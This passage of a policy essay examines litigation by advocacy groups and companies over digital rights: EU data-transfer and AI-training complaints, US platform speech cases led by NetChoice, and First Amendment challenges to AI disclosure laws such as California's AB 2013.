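In *Big Brother Watch v. United Kingdom*, civil liberties groups and journalists challenged British bulk interception after Snowden's leaks. In May 2021 the European Court of Human Rights held that states may intercept communications in bulk if they have safeguards at every stage. It also found that the British system had violated the right to privacy, because no independent body approved the warrants, and had given journalists' material too little protection. Parliament had already replaced the law in 2016 and given judicial commissioners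 a say over warrants, and the government strengthened the rules on journalists' material in 2023. The groups won better procedures, but their case also led the court to approve bulk interception, which they opposed.

The oldest court victory has been the most durable. The EU has had no data retention directive since 2014, although the Commission consulted the public on new legislation in 2025.

### Data transfers: two wins and a third agreement

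Companies may send personal data freely to a foreign country if the European Commission decides that the country protects it adequately. The Commission approved Safe Harbour for the United States in 2000, the Privacy Shield in 2016 and the current Data Privacy Framework in July 2023. After each of Schrems's wins, the EU and the United States negotiated a replacement in which the United States offered somewhat stronger protections.

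Safe Harbour relied mainly on companies' promises. The Privacy Shield added an ombudsperson to handle complaints about spying, but the Court of Justice found in 2020 that the ombudsperson could not give binding orders to the intelligence agencies. President Biden then signed an order limiting surveillance, and his attorney general set up a Data Protection Review Court for Europeans' complaints. noyb's *US Supreme Court just blew up EU-US Data Transfers* calls the current framework largely a copy of the earlier ones. That seems too harsh, since the review court can bind the agencies. However, a president can revoke the order that protects the court.

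The rulings changed less for companies. In 2020 the court left standard contractual clauses in place. Companies can use these Commission-approved terms instead if they check the destination country's law, so most transfers continued. In May 2023 the Irish regulator fined Meta €1.2 billion for relying on the clauses and ordered it to suspend its transfers, but the new framework took effect before the deadline. The General Court later ordered the Commission itself to pay the plaintiff, Thomas Bindl, €400 in damages for an unlawful transfer, according to Duball's *European General Court renders impactful decision in data transfer litigation*.

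Philippe Latombe, a French member of parliament, challenged the 2023 framework directly, arguing that the review court is not independent and that American agencies collect data in bulk without a judge's prior approval. *General Court Confirms Adequacy of U.S. Data Protection* (Pingen and Wahl, 2025) explains why the General Court dismissed the case. The General Court held that the review court's judges have enough protection from dismissal, that foreign safeguards need only be equivalent in substance, and that judicial review after collection is enough. It had to assess the framework as it stood in July 2023, which kept the Trump administration's later conduct largely out of the case.

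That conduct is now the main threat to the framework. The Commission relied on the independence of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American companies' privacy promises. On June 29, 2026, in *Trump v. Slaughter*, the Supreme Court let the president dismiss FTC commissioners without cause. noyb counted 259 references to the FTC in the Commission's decision and asked for the decision to be withdrawn. Europe's data protection regulators asked for a review.

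Duball (2026), in *EU, US officials unmoved by litigation potentially impacting Data Privacy Framework*, reports that in November EU and US officials saw no threat to the framework. They said the FTC still enforces the companies' commitments and the judgment mainly concerns commercial privacy, not government access. Latombe's appeal was still pending, and Schrems had not filed the new challenge he announced in July. The lapse of Section 702 may complicate that challenge, because the 2020 ruling relied heavily on the law.

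Schrems won twice, although the Commission, the member states and the industry all defended the agreements. *Explaining the Success of Litigation Strategies in the Schrems Cases*, by Terpan and Saurugger, attributes this to five conditions present in both cases: many groups were ready to litigate, their legal arguments were strong, they could build on earlier wins, the public was paying attention, and the court wanted public support. At least 71 organisations publicly backed Schrems, and 13 of the 23 people at noyb were lawyers.

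The legal argument is the most convincing of the five, because the judges compared binding Charter rights with American assurances that Europeans could not enforce. The evidence on public attention is thinner. In the years before the 2015 ruling, *Le Monde* mentioned Snowden 929 times but Safe Harbour only 39 times, and Terpan and Saurugger accept that they cannot prove public attention influenced the judges. They also studied only victories. Latombe's defeat offers a partial check, since he sued while noyb waited for the result, and after the United States had improved its safeguards.

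### Many privacy cases, few about content moderation

Groups have sued far less often over what platforms remove or leave up than over data protection. Golunova and Tas attribute this partly to differences in the law. The GDPR contains precise duties, which non-profits in some countries can enforce without a mandate from any individual. The Digital Services Act, the EU's 2022 law on platforms, leaves companies much more freedom to set their own terms. A drivers' group used the GDPR to make Uber and Ola disclose data about how they monitored drivers. Before the Digital Services Act, groups challenging platforms' content decisions had to improvise with national law, and a Polish drug policy charity spent about five years establishing that Facebook had unlawfully blocked its pages.

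Golunova and Tas also note that the groups want different things. HateAid, a German organisation, sued Twitter for leaving antisemitic posts up, while the Polish charity's supporters wanted platforms to remove less. This disagreement may prove a more lasting obstacle than the law, because the legal tools are improving. In October 2025 the Dutch group Bits of Freedom won an order under the Digital Services Act requiring Meta to let users keep a feed that does not rely on profiling. AI could divide groups in the same way, since privacy organisations broadly agree about training data but not about what a chatbot should refuse to say.

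### Complaints against AI companies

In June 2024 noyb complained in 11 countries about Meta's plan to train AI on Facebook and Instagram posts. Meta paused the plan within days at the Irish regulator's request. In December the European Data Protection Board, which brings the national regulators together, advised that companies may sometimes train AI on personal data without consent, provided they have a "legitimate interest" that people's rights do not outweigh. Meta made its opt-out clearer and began training in May 2025, after a Cologne court refused a German consumer group's request to stop it.

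The result was similar for X. The Irish regulator took the company to court in August 2024 over the training of its chatbot, Grok, and noyb filed nine complaints. X agreed not to use the European posts it had gathered over the previous three months, but did not agree to stop training on later posts.

noyb's complaints about false statements have moved more slowly. After the complaint about a wrong date of birth, it filed another in 2025 for Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian whom ChatGPT had falsely described as the murderer of two of his children. By the end of that year no regulator had announced a decision against OpenAI in either case.

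Even a clear win may achieve little if the company has no presence in Europe. noyb, Privacy International and other groups complained in 2021 about Clearview AI, an American company that built a face recognition service from photos scraped off the internet. Regulators in Italy, Greece and France each fined it €20 million the next year. Clearview did not pay, and in October 2025 noyb filed a criminal complaint in Austria against the company and its managers.

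### The Digital Omnibus

In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the GDPR, the AI Act and other digital laws. The Commission expects it to save businesses €5 billion by 2029 (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining Digital Omnibus*). One amendment would settle the dispute over AI training largely in the companies' favour.

The member states agreed on their position on October 21, 2026. A new GDPR article would let companies develop and run AI systems on personal data without consent if they have a legitimate interest. Cornelißen (2026) notes in *Daten-Omnibus* that companies already rely on this argument, but that its legality is disputed. People would keep a right to object. Ströbele Romero (2026) reports in *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* that noyb called the change "digital expropriation" and other groups called it a blanket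 permission. Calling it a blanket permission is an overstatement, since companies would still have to weigh their interest against people's rights, but users seldom know enough about training to object.

According to Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, the member states rejected one of the Commission's proposals and kept the existing definition of personal data. The Commission's narrower definition would have excluded from the GDPR many records in which codes replace names. Nothing in this part of the package is law yet. Parliament expects to adopt its position in February 2027, and negotiations between the institutions will follow.

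The Omnibus could also make it harder for the groups to gather evidence. Uber drivers built their case using requests for personal data, and the Commission proposed letting companies refuse requests they consider abusive. A European Trade Union Institute study concluded that the Omnibus would weaken employees' data rights, according to Turki's *Digitaler Omnibus* (2026).

The changes to the AI Act have moved faster. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026) presents them as a simplification that keeps the law's main provisions. The changes took effect in July 2026 and postponed several deadlines, so companies got relief from parts of the Act without going to court.

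### Can groups sue under the AI Act?

The AI Act gives advocacy groups fewer legal tools than the GDPR does. It has a complaint channel, but no equivalent of the GDPR right to take a regulator to court for ignoring a complaint. It also doesn't give individuals their own right to damages.

Groups can try the Representative Actions Directive of 2020 instead. It lets organisations approved by a member state seek court orders against companies that break certain EU laws, including the AI Act under its Article 110. Approved organisations can seek an injunction without a mandate from individual consumers or proof that anyone has suffered a loss. The directive offers outsiders much more than the American frontier AI laws do. noyb obtained approval in Austria and Ireland in 2024.

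But the directive protects the collective interests of consumers, and a judge might decide that a failure to test for biological weapons risk concerns public safety instead. Developers could also argue that national courts cannot hear such cases, because the Act gives the Commission exclusive power to enforce its rules on general-purpose models. The Court of Justice has not settled either question.

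From December 9, 2026, member states must apply a revised product liability directive that covers software, including AI, so people harmed by AI will also be able to seek compensation under it. In 2025, the Commission abandoned a separate proposal on AI liability that would have made fault easier to prove.

### Does litigation build regulation?

The rights that European advocacy groups enforced came from legislators, who wrote the 1995 data protection law, the Charter and the GDPR. Judges then turned broad principles into specific duties, such as independent approval, time limits and the separation of stored data. The Digital Freedom Fund can fairly count those duties as regulation that litigation helped to build. But in the retention cases, governments could continue much of what they had been doing if they met those duties.

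The Schrems cases do not fit well with Rosenberg's view that courts need political support. The member states that intervened in these cases always backed the Commission, but the Court of Justice ruled against it. Rosenberg does accept that judges can strike measures down, as they did with both data-transfer agreements. Groups have had less success when they asked for continuing control over a company. Clearview ignored its fines, and Meta resumed its plan within a year.

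Legislators can also rewrite the GDPR, as the Omnibus shows, but they cannot amend the Charter with an ordinary law. If the AI training article passes, groups can ask a national judge to refer it to the Court of Justice in Luxembourg. Privacy has this protection because the Charter lists it as a right. A group worried about catastrophic risk would have to rely on broader rights, such as the rights to life and private life that Urgenda relied on in the Dutch climate case.

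### What would settle the question

Data on what companies store and how often officials use it would measure the success of litigation better than the number of laws struck down. Germany and France are a natural comparison, because Germany stopped enforcing its general retention law in 2017 and France kept most of its own. An audit of phone companies in both countries, along with the share of serious crimes that police solved, would show how much the rulings changed and whether governments need the data as much as they say. The comparison will become harder if the German justice ministry's December 2025 proposal to have IP addresses stored for three months becomes law.

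For AI, the final wording of the Omnibus will be the best evidence of whether the groups' gains last. If it requires companies to give people clear notice and an easy way to object before training begins, roughly what regulators obtained from Meta after the complaints, the groups will have shaped a rule that binds every developer. If it gives companies more freedom than Meta had in 2025, the complaints will have gained Europeans little beyond a year's delay.

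## Platform law: who benefits from the speech precedents?

European privacy groups could rely on rights that legislators had written to protect privacy, but American groups defending internet users had to persuade judges that the First Amendment applied fully online. The ACLU did so in *Reno v. ACLU* (1997). Companies now rely on that ruling too, mostly through the trade association NetChoice.

### What the ACLU won in 1997

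The Communications Decency Act of 1996 made it a crime to send minors "indecent" messages online, or to post "patently offensive" material where they could see it. The penalty was up to two years in prison and a $250,000 fine, according to the ACLU. The ACLU sued on the day President Clinton signed the law, together with EFF, EPIC and small publishers of information on subjects such as safer sex. Technology companies were also involved from the start, with Microsoft, America Online and others joining a second suit by the American Library Association that the courts combined with the first.

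Justice John Paul Stevens concluded that the law would also suppress speech between adults, because publishers could not tell how old their readers were. Congress had not defined either of the key terms, and a frank discussion of birth control might have been a crime. Publishers could defend themselves by showing that they had required a credit card or proof of age, but most non-commercial sites could not afford such checks. Stevens also thought that parents could use filtering software, which would restrict less speech. All nine justices voted against most of the challenged rules, though two would have let the rules apply to adults who wrote only to people they knew to be minors.

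Reno v. ACLU gave online speech the same protection as print and made the government prove that no milder rule would work. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which protects websites from most lawsuits over what their users post, survived because the ACLU had not challenged it.

### Age checks return

In 1998 Congress tried again with the Child Online Protection Act, which covered only commercial websites and only sexual material "harmful to minors". The ACLU sued again, and a judge blocked the law before anyone could enforce it. In 2004 the Supreme Court kept the block in place by five votes to four. The majority thought filters might work better than criminal penalties, partly because they can stop foreign pornography, which American prosecutors cannot reach. After a trial, the judge blocked the law permanently in 2007, and the Supreme Court declined the government's last appeal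 in 2009, so the law never took effect.

Texas passed a similar law in 2023, requiring commercial websites to check visitors' ages if more than a third of their content is sexual material harmful to minors. The Free Speech Coalition, the adult industry's trade association, sued with help from ACLU lawyers. Judge David Ezra blocked the law because Texas had less restrictive options, but the Fifth Circuit restored the age checks, according to Tech Policy Press' *Supreme Court Ruling Shifts Ground on Online Age Verification and Free Speech*.

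The Supreme Court upheld Texas's age checks for online adult content by six votes to three in *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (June 2025). Justice Clarence Thomas reasoned that minors have no right to see such material, so states may demand proof of age, as they do for alcohol. In his view this burdens adults only incidentally, so intermediate scrutiny is enough. He said the ACLU's cases were different because Congress had banned the speech itself and offered age checks only as a defence. Justice Elena Kagan, dissenting, argued for strict scrutiny because the law targets speech based on its content, though she thought Texas might pass that test too. FIRE's *Supreme Court case upholding age-verification for online adult content newly references* calls the decision apparently "outcome-driven".

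Kagan has the better reading of the 2004 case, in which the justices applied strict scrutiny to a law with a very similar age-check defence. Still, much of *Reno* survives. A state still cannot ban indecent speech between adults online, and Thomas's reasoning depends on minors having no right to see the material, whereas they do have a right to see most social media posts. But the ACLU has lost the principle that an age check is itself too heavy a burden on adults.

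Few technology companies helped to defend that principle. Masnick (2026), in *Moral Panic Beats First Amendment In Sixth Circuit's Ohio Social Media Ruling*, criticises most of the internet industry for staying out of the case to avoid siding with pornography sites. States now cite *Paxton* to defend age limits on those companies' own services.

### Why trade associations took over

NetChoice brought its first suit over young people online in 2009, against a Maine privacy law that the state later repealed, according to Pluribus News. In 2022, NetChoice had nine full-time staff but $34 million in revenue, enough to hire leading Supreme Court lawyers.

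Standing rules also favour companies. The Fifth Circuit (2026) heard two challenges to a Texas law that required platforms to filter what minors see. It held that plaintiffs led by Students Engaged in Advancing Texas, a youth organisation, had no standing to challenge the filtering rule. The court kept the rule blocked in a case brought by trade associations for companies that would have to obey it, so the young people whose reading was at stake could win on that point only through the industry's lawsuit.

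### What *Moody* decided

In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), on the Florida and Texas content moderation laws, Kagan, writing for the majority, compared a main feed such as Facebook's to a newspaper's opinion page. A platform that ranks and removes posts under its own standards expresses a view about which speech is worth reading, even if it leaves most posts alone. A state therefore may not interfere simply to create what it considers a better balance of opinions. Kagan left open whether the same protection covers a feed that only responds to users' behaviour and shows them more of whatever they clicked on before.

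The justices still sent both cases back, because the lower courts had not weighed the laws' unconstitutional applications against all their legitimate ones, as a facial challenge requires. The parties had argued almost entirely about the platforms' main feeds, and nobody had examined how the laws might apply to Gmail's spam filter, payments on Venmo or customer reviews on Etsy.

Both sides claimed victory. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Moody v. NetChoice, LLC; NetChoice, LLC v. Paxton* stresses that governments may not control platforms' editorial judgments. EPIC's *Supreme Court Deals Blow to Big Tech's Campaign to Immunize Itself* (2024) argues that the protection covers decisions about content but not neutral design choices. EPIC slightly overstates the ruling, because the Court left open whether neutral design choices are protected.

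The Florida case is ongoing. In June 2026 Judge Robert Hinkle, who first blocked the law five years earlier, declined to rule for either side without a trial. Masnick (2026) reports in *Judge Says Florida's Social Media Law Is "Literally Impossible" To Obey* that Hinkle again found strong protection for moderation but had to follow *Moody* on facial challenges.

### NetChoice's record by late 2026

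NetChoice reported that it was a plaintiff in six ongoing lawsuits in 2023 and 19 in August 2025. On November 13, 2026, its website listed 27 cases in 18 states, though not all are active and some are about taxes or online marketplaces. That day, *NetChoice Sues New York* (Foster, 2026) announced a challenge to social media warning labels. On November 25, *NetChoice sues N.Y, Vermont over kids' online laws* (Dickerson, 2026) reported further suits against both states.

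NetChoice has done much better in trial courts than on appeal. According to Pluribus News, by September 2024 trial judges had granted temporary injunctions in nine of the ten suits it had filed since 2021. In a review of its year, NetChoice (2025) counted ten new suits and four permanent injunctions. Three of those injunctions were against age-check or parental consent laws in Arkansas, Ohio and Louisiana.

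| Law | Main rule | Latest known position |
|---|---|---|
| Arkansas (2023) | Age checks | Permanently blocked, March 2025 |
| Louisiana | Age checks and parental consent | Permanently blocked, December 2025 |
| Virginia | One hour a day for under-16s unless parents allow more | Blocked, February 2026 |
| Texas (2023) | Filtering of what minors see | Blocked; injunction upheld on appeal, July 2026 |
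| Tennessee | Age checks and parental consent | NetChoice won its appeal against a refusal to block the law, 2026 |
| Ohio | Parental consent under 16 | NetChoice lost on appeal, June 2026; ruling on hold |
| Georgia | Parental consent under 16 | NetChoice lost on appeal, October 2026 |
| Florida (2024) | No accounts under 14; parental consent at 14 and 15 | Enforceable during the appeal, since November 2025 |
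| Mississippi | Age checks and parental consent | Enforceable during the case, since 2025 |
| California (2022) | Privacy and design rules for services that children use | Partly enforceable after a March 2026 appeal |
| California (2024) | Limits on personalised feeds for minors | Mostly enforceable after a 2025 appeal |

A company can lose an interim ruling and still win the case. When the Supreme Court let Mississippi enforce its law in August 2025, Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote separately that the law was "likely unconstitutional".

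*Moody*'s requirements for facial challenges explain several of the defeats. The Georgia law requires platforms to check ages, get parental consent for users under 16 and limit the personal data they use to show those users ads. Judge Kevin Newsom rejected the challenge because NetChoice had not even listed all its members that the law covers. Reason's *Eleventh Circuit Rejects Netchoice's Challenge* (2026) quotes Newsom as saying his court had "learned the facial-challenge lesson the hard way", since the Supreme Court had set aside his court's ruling in *Moody*.

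In California the largest companies have begun to sue in their own names, which lets them challenge a law as it applies to them. Meta, Google and TikTok sued over the state's limits on personalised feeds. In August 2026 a judge largely rejected their argument that the features at issue are protected speech, according to EPIC (2026), which had filed a brief supporting the state.

A trade association challenging a frontier AI law would find it easier to do the application-by-application analysis that *Moody* requires. California's SB 53 covers a few developers and lists their duties, so lawyers could address every application in one brief. But that analysis could also hurt the challengers, because duties such as reporting a dangerous incident look constitutional in most applications.

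### Ohio and the question of whose rights

An Ohio law requires platforms likely to attract children to get a parent's consent before anyone under 16 opens an account. In *NetChoice, LLC v. Yost* (2026), the Sixth Circuit voted two to one to reverse the permanent injunction against the law, but the two judges in the majority gave different reasons.

Of the three judges, only Eric Clay concluded that the law satisfies the First Amendment. He applied strict scrutiny and thought the state's evidence, including the Surgeon General's warnings about depression and body image, much stronger than California's evidence on violent video games in 2011. He also saw parental consent as a small burden aimed precisely at the harm of children using social media unsupervised. Judge Alice Batchelder doubted that strict scrutiny was the right standard and did not decide whether the law passes, because NetChoice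 had not met *Moody*'s requirements. Judge Kevin Ritz dissented, finding that the law fails strict scrutiny.

Clay and Batchelder agreed that NetChoice may not sue on behalf of its members' young users. Courts often let sellers defend their customers' rights, as booksellers do for readers, but Clay refused because the platforms profit from the habits that Ohio considers harmful. He wrote that NetChoice would presumably want the broadest possible speech right even if it were "entirely exploitative of and deleterious to minors". He stressed that the conflict was unusual and that he did not expect the same result where platforms and speakers want the same thing.

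Clay's reasoning could disadvantage small sites such as Dreamwidth, a blogging service and NetChoice member. Dreamwidth does not use an algorithm to choose what its users see, and Clay suggested that such a site may have no protected speech of its own. If it cannot rely on its users' rights either, it has a weaker case than Instagram, although it lacks the features that worried Ohio. An AI company that invokes its users' right to receive information could face the same objection about conflicting interests, especially in a case about children and chatbots.

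*Flawed Appellate Decision Upholding an Online Parental-Consent Mandate Merits Reversal* (Calvert, 2026) called the Sixth Circuit's ruling "an unusual setback" for NetChoice. NetChoice has since lost in Georgia as well, which makes the setback seem less unusual. The Sixth Circuit has put its decision on hold while NetChoice asks the Supreme Court to hear the case. MediaPost's *NetChoice To SCOTUS* (2026) reported in October that a petition was coming.

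### Coates's count

Coates (2015), in *Corporate Speech & the First Amendment*, tried to measure how much businesses had gained from speech law. He recorded who won and whether the parties were businesses, individuals or others in all 423 Supreme Court decisions on speech, press or assembly since 1946. He divided the cases at 1976, when Public Citizen's lawyers won protection for drug price advertisements.

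| Supreme Court speech cases | Before the 1976 ruling | After it |
|---|---|---|
| Share involving a business | 26% | 34% |
| Business cases per year | 1.5 | 2.2 |
| Cases involving individuals per year | 4.3 | 3.6 |
| Businesses' win rate | 20% | 55% |
| Individuals' win rate | 41% | 55% |

The type of business also changed. Before 1976, the only businesses to get a law struck down on speech grounds were sellers of expression, such as newspapers and film companies. Coates examined the 14 federal appeals decisions from 2014 that cited the Supreme Court's main test for commercial speech. Businesses challenged the government in nine and won five. By Coates's count, only one of the nine challengers, an outdoor advertising company, sold expression.

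Coates acknowledges that the justices choose their own cases and that parties tend to settle predictable disputes, which pushes win rates towards 50%. The rise from 20% may therefore partly reflect which cases reached the Court. His statement that "nearly half" of First Amendment challenges now benefit businesses is stronger than his Supreme Court figure of about a third.

A larger problem is that Coates counted cases by party, and the winning party is not always the one that benefits. He classes *New York Times v. Sullivan*, the 1964 libel ruling that protects anyone who criticises an official, as a business case, but not Public Citizen's advertising victory, which companies have used ever since. He shows convincingly that companies go to court over speech more often and win more often than they used to, but not that other speakers lose as a result.

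His data end in 2014, and no comparable count covers the years since. NetChoice's docket suggests that the trend has continued, but it covers only one litigant and leaves out individuals' cases.

### The groups disagree

EFF and EPIC were both plaintiffs in *Reno*, but they now often file briefs on opposite sides. In the Georgia case, *Brief of Amici Curiae American Civil Liberties Union* (2025) backed NetChoice, and its signatories included EFF, the Center for Democracy & Technology, and groups representing libraries and LGBT people. These groups argue that age checks threaten adults' anonymity and cut some teenagers off from communities and information they cannot find at home. A brief from the State of Utah (2025) and 31 other states supported Georgia.

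EPIC, a privacy group, worries that companies could also use the speech precedents against privacy laws. In 2023 a trial judge blocked all of California's design code, including its limits on collecting children's data. EPIC's *Far From a Punt, SCOTUS's NetChoice Decision Crushes Big Tech's Big Litigation* argues that the judge's reasoning would make every data protection law presumptively unconstitutional, and calls that reasoning a "get-out-of-regulation free card". EPIC supported the state in that case and in X Corp.'s challenge to a California reporting law, where EFF supported X.

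In *Moody*, the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights argued in an amicus brief that the Florida and Texas laws were unconstitutional, but urged the justices not to make the industry immune from regulation. The Court's opinion came close to that position.

Both camps have evidence for their view. Some age limits harm users and small publishers. When Mississippi's law took effect in August 2025, Bluesky, a much smaller rival of X, blocked the whole state because it could not afford to check everyone's age, and Dreamwidth soon did the same. Adults in Mississippi lost access to lawful speech, the result Stevens feared in 1997. But a rule against using a child's personal data to choose advertisements stops nobody from speaking or reading, and NetChoice challenged Georgia's version in the same lawsuit as the state's age limit.

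Advocates also sometimes overstate the burden. FIRE's *NetChoice, LLC v. Yost* describes the Ohio law as requiring all users, including adults, to verify their age, but Ohio's lawyer told the trial judge that platforms could accept whatever age a user gave. FIRE might reasonably distrust that assurance, since a later attorney general could read the law more strictly.

An advocacy group can support only part of a company's case to avoid helping the company block rules the group favors. For example, it could ask a judge to strike down a law's requirement to check every user's age but keep its limits on data collection. The same approach would work if a state passed an AI statute that both restricted who may use a chatbot and required the developer to secure its model weights. Users have a strong interest in who may use the chatbot, but the security rule affects only the company's conduct.

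### Comparing states and recounting the cases

Courts' differing rulings have created a natural experiment. Researchers could compare Mississippi and Florida, where platforms must obey age limits, with Arkansas and Louisiana, where judges have blocked them. If many adults abandon their accounts or small sites keep withdrawing in Mississippi and Florida, the ACLU and EFF are right that NetChoice's victories protect users. EPIC's case would be stronger if only the largest platforms lose users, most of them children, and if teenagers' sleep or mental health improves.

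Coates's count also needs repeating, this time to find out who relied on each precedent afterwards. A researcher could take every later decision that cites *Reno* or *Moody* in striking down a law and record whether the winner was a company, a non-profit or an individual, and whether the law had restricted users or only the company. The Supreme Court may add evidence if it takes the Ohio case. If it ruled that trade associations cannot speak for young users, groups such as the ACLU would have to find teenagers and parents willing to be plaintiffs, which would show how many of them want what NetChoice has been asking for.

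## Can a state make AI developers disclose their risks and data?

Most of the laws NetChoice has challenged limit who may use a platform or what it shows users, but the state frontier AI laws rely mainly on disclosure. Companies can challenge disclosure laws too, because the First Amendment also protects the choice not to speak.

The outcome depends largely on which legal test a judge applies. On November 18, 2026, xAI asked the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, to apply the strictest test to a California law on training data. If the court agrees, companies will also have a strong argument against parts of SB 53.

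### Three tests

Judges start from strict scrutiny because a rule about what a company must say regulates the content of speech. They apply less demanding tests to commercial speech, which under the narrowest definition is speech that only proposes a sale.

The intermediate test comes from *Central Hudson* (1980), in which the Supreme Court struck down New York's ban on advertisements that encouraged people to use more electricity. Under this test, the state must have a substantial interest, and the rule must directly advance that interest without being more extensive than necessary.

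The easiest test for a state to meet comes from *Zauderer* (1985). Philip Zauderer, an Ohio lawyer, advertised to women injured by the Dalkon Shield contraceptive. He promised that clients who lost would owe no legal fees, but did not mention that they might owe court costs. The Supreme Court let Ohio discipline him for the omission, reasoning that advertisers have little constitutional interest in withholding facts about their own services. Under *Zauderer*, a state may make a business disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial" information if the rule is reasonably related to a substantial state interest and does not unduly burden speech.

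*NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018) made that test harder to rely on. California required licensed crisis pregnancy centres, which try to persuade women not to have abortions, to tell clients that the state offered free or low-cost abortions. Although the notice was true, the Supreme Court held, five to four, that *Zauderer* did not cover it, because it described the state's services instead of the centres' own and because abortion is a controversial topic. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote that the Court was not questioning long-accepted health and safety warnings or factual disclosures about commercial products. Justice Stephen Breyer warned in dissent that the reasoning put many ordinary disclosure laws in doubt.

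Breyer was at least partly right. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026), in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, describe judges as divided on what counts as commercial speech and when *Zauderer* applies. Some judges use it for nearly any factual disclosure by a business, while others treat it as a narrow exception to *Central Hudson*. A minority would apply it only to disclosures that correct misleading advertisements. Few AI disclosure rules would qualify under that view, because most do not correct advertisements.

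### Where the Ninth Circuit has drawn the line

In *CTIA v. Berkeley* (2019), the wireless industry's trade association challenged, on free speech grounds, a city rule that made phone shops warn customers that carrying a phone in a pocket might exceed federal guidelines for radiation exposure. Scientists disagree about the danger, but the Ninth Circuit upheld the rule under *Zauderer* because the notice was literally true and did not make shops take sides in a heated political controversy. The city still lost in 2020, when a trial judge held that federal law preempted the notice, after the Federal Communications Commission had objected to it. A state could likewise win the free speech argument over an AI law and then lose on preemption.

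Later panels were stricter about scientific disputes. In 2023 the Ninth Circuit rejected California's cancer warning for glyphosate, the weedkiller in Roundup, because scientific bodies disagreed about whether it causes cancer.

AB 587, a California law from 2022, required large social media companies to publish their terms of service and report to the attorney general twice a year. Companies had to report whether and how they defined hate speech, extremism, disinformation, harassment and foreign political interference. They also had to report how many posts they had flagged in each category, what they had done about them and how many people had seen them. Fines could reach $15,000 a day. X sued, but a trial judge applied *Zauderer* and refused to block the law.

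The Ninth Circuit reversed that decision in *X Corp. v. Bonta* (September 2024) and applied strict scrutiny to the reporting rules. It held that making X describe its moderation policies in the state's categories would force the company to reveal its opinions on controversial political topics. The judges suggested that California could still require platforms to publish their terms of service and existing moderation policies. In February 2025 California settled, agreed not to enforce the reporting rules and paid about $345,000 of X's legal fees.

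*NetChoice v. Bonta*, decided a few weeks before X's case, is closer to AI safety. California's design code for children made companies assess, before launching a service, whether it could expose children to harmful material, and write a plan to reduce the risk. Although companies had to show the assessments only to the attorney general, and only on request, the Ninth Circuit applied strict scrutiny and kept this part of the code blocked. The judges objected to this duty because it concerned the risk of children seeing speech that the state disfavoured, but they said that a duty to measure and report other kinds of risk might be acceptable.

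States have had more success in court when they require companies to report plain figures. In *Stolfi* (2025) the Ninth Circuit upheld an Oregon law that makes drug companies report pricing information to a state agency, which publishes whatever is not a trade secret. The court treated the reports as commercial speech with no independent expressive meaning.

According to Law360's *9th Circ. Pauses Some Calif. Climate Disclosure Requirements*, the Ninth Circuit's November 2026 climate ruling lets California require companies to report greenhouse gases from their own operations and the energy they buy, but temporarily blocks the duties to report other indirect emissions and climate-related financial risk. The financial risk rules had already been on hold since November 2025 (King & Spalding, *Ninth Circuit Hears Oral Argument on California's SB 253 and SB 261*, 2026). A company can calculate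 emissions from the fuel it burns, but it has to estimate what its suppliers and customers emit and predict how climate change will affect its finances. If the court is distinguishing measurement from prediction, much of what SB 53 requires developers to disclose about catastrophic risk would fall in the same category as the reporting it blocked.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, which challenged the climate laws, had backed the social media company X in 2024. After X won, the Chamber argued that the ruling strengthened its own case, according to Law360's *Chamber Says X Ruling Boosts Bid To Nix Calif. Climate Laws*. Galanter expected repeat players to use precedent this way.

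Courts have split on warnings written by officials. In 2024 the Fifth Circuit restored Texas's age checks for pornography sites but blocked a requirement that the sites warn that pornography is addictive. In November 2025 a federal judge in Denver blocked a Colorado law that required social media companies to warn young users about harm to their health. NetChoice's suit over New York's warning labels is pending. But the Fifth Circuit upheld graphic cigarette warnings in 2024 under *Zauderer*, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the tobacco companies' appeal. The evidence that smoking kills is overwhelming, while researchers still argue about how much social media harms teenagers. A state that made developers warn about AI catastrophe would be in a position much closer to Colorado's than to the tobacco regulators'.

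### What AB 2013 requires

California's AB 2013 covers generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images or other content. Its central duty is to post a "high-level summary" of the data used to develop the system. Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, counts 12 topics that a summary must cover. They include:

- the sources or owners of the datasets, and roughly how many data points they contain;
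- whether the developer bought or licensed them, and whether they contain copyrighted material or personal information;
- when the developer collected the data, and whether it is still collecting;
- how the data serves the system's purpose, and whether and why the developer cleaned it;
- whether the developer used synthetic data, which is data generated for training instead of collected from the world.

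The law applies to companies of any size and to free services. It covers systems released since January 2022, including those no longer in regular use, according to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law*. It exempts some systems built for security, aviation and defence.

AB 2013 sets no penalty, but the state can probably enforce it through California's Unfair Competition Law. Private plaintiffs can also sue under that law if they have lost money or property through an unlawful business practice. In principle, this gives outsiders a way to sue that SB 53 does not.

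### xAI's three claims

xAI, the maker of the chatbot Grok, sued on December 29, 2025, three days before AB 2013 took effect. The company, which has since been renamed SpaceXAI, made three constitutional claims.

xAI's trade secrets claim relies on the Fifth Amendment, which forbids the government from taking private property without compensation. Trade secrets can be property, and xAI says the summaries would destroy the value of its secrets. xAI has a helpful precedent from 2002, when a federal appeals court in Boston struck down a Massachusetts law that made tobacco companies give the state each brand's ingredients, which the state could then publish. Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, adds that the California law's reach back to 2022 could help xAI, because a company could not have expected to disclose data it gathered before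 the law existed.

But Massachusetts wanted full lists, while California asks for summaries. OpenAI and Anthropic posted theirs without suing, and Sokhansanj considers OpenAI's especially general. If the attorney general accepts a summary that vague, xAI will struggle to show that complying means giving away anything valuable. xAI replied in September that even a partial account of its sources could tell rivals what data to collect. That may be true of an unusual source, but xAI has already posted a summary that names only broad groups. The EU's AI Act also requires a public summary, so staying silent in California would protect less than xAI suggests.

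Second, the company claims that the law is too vague. Neither the statute nor the attorney general has yet explained how detailed a "high-level" summary must be. This is a flaw that the legislature or the attorney general could fix with a few examples.

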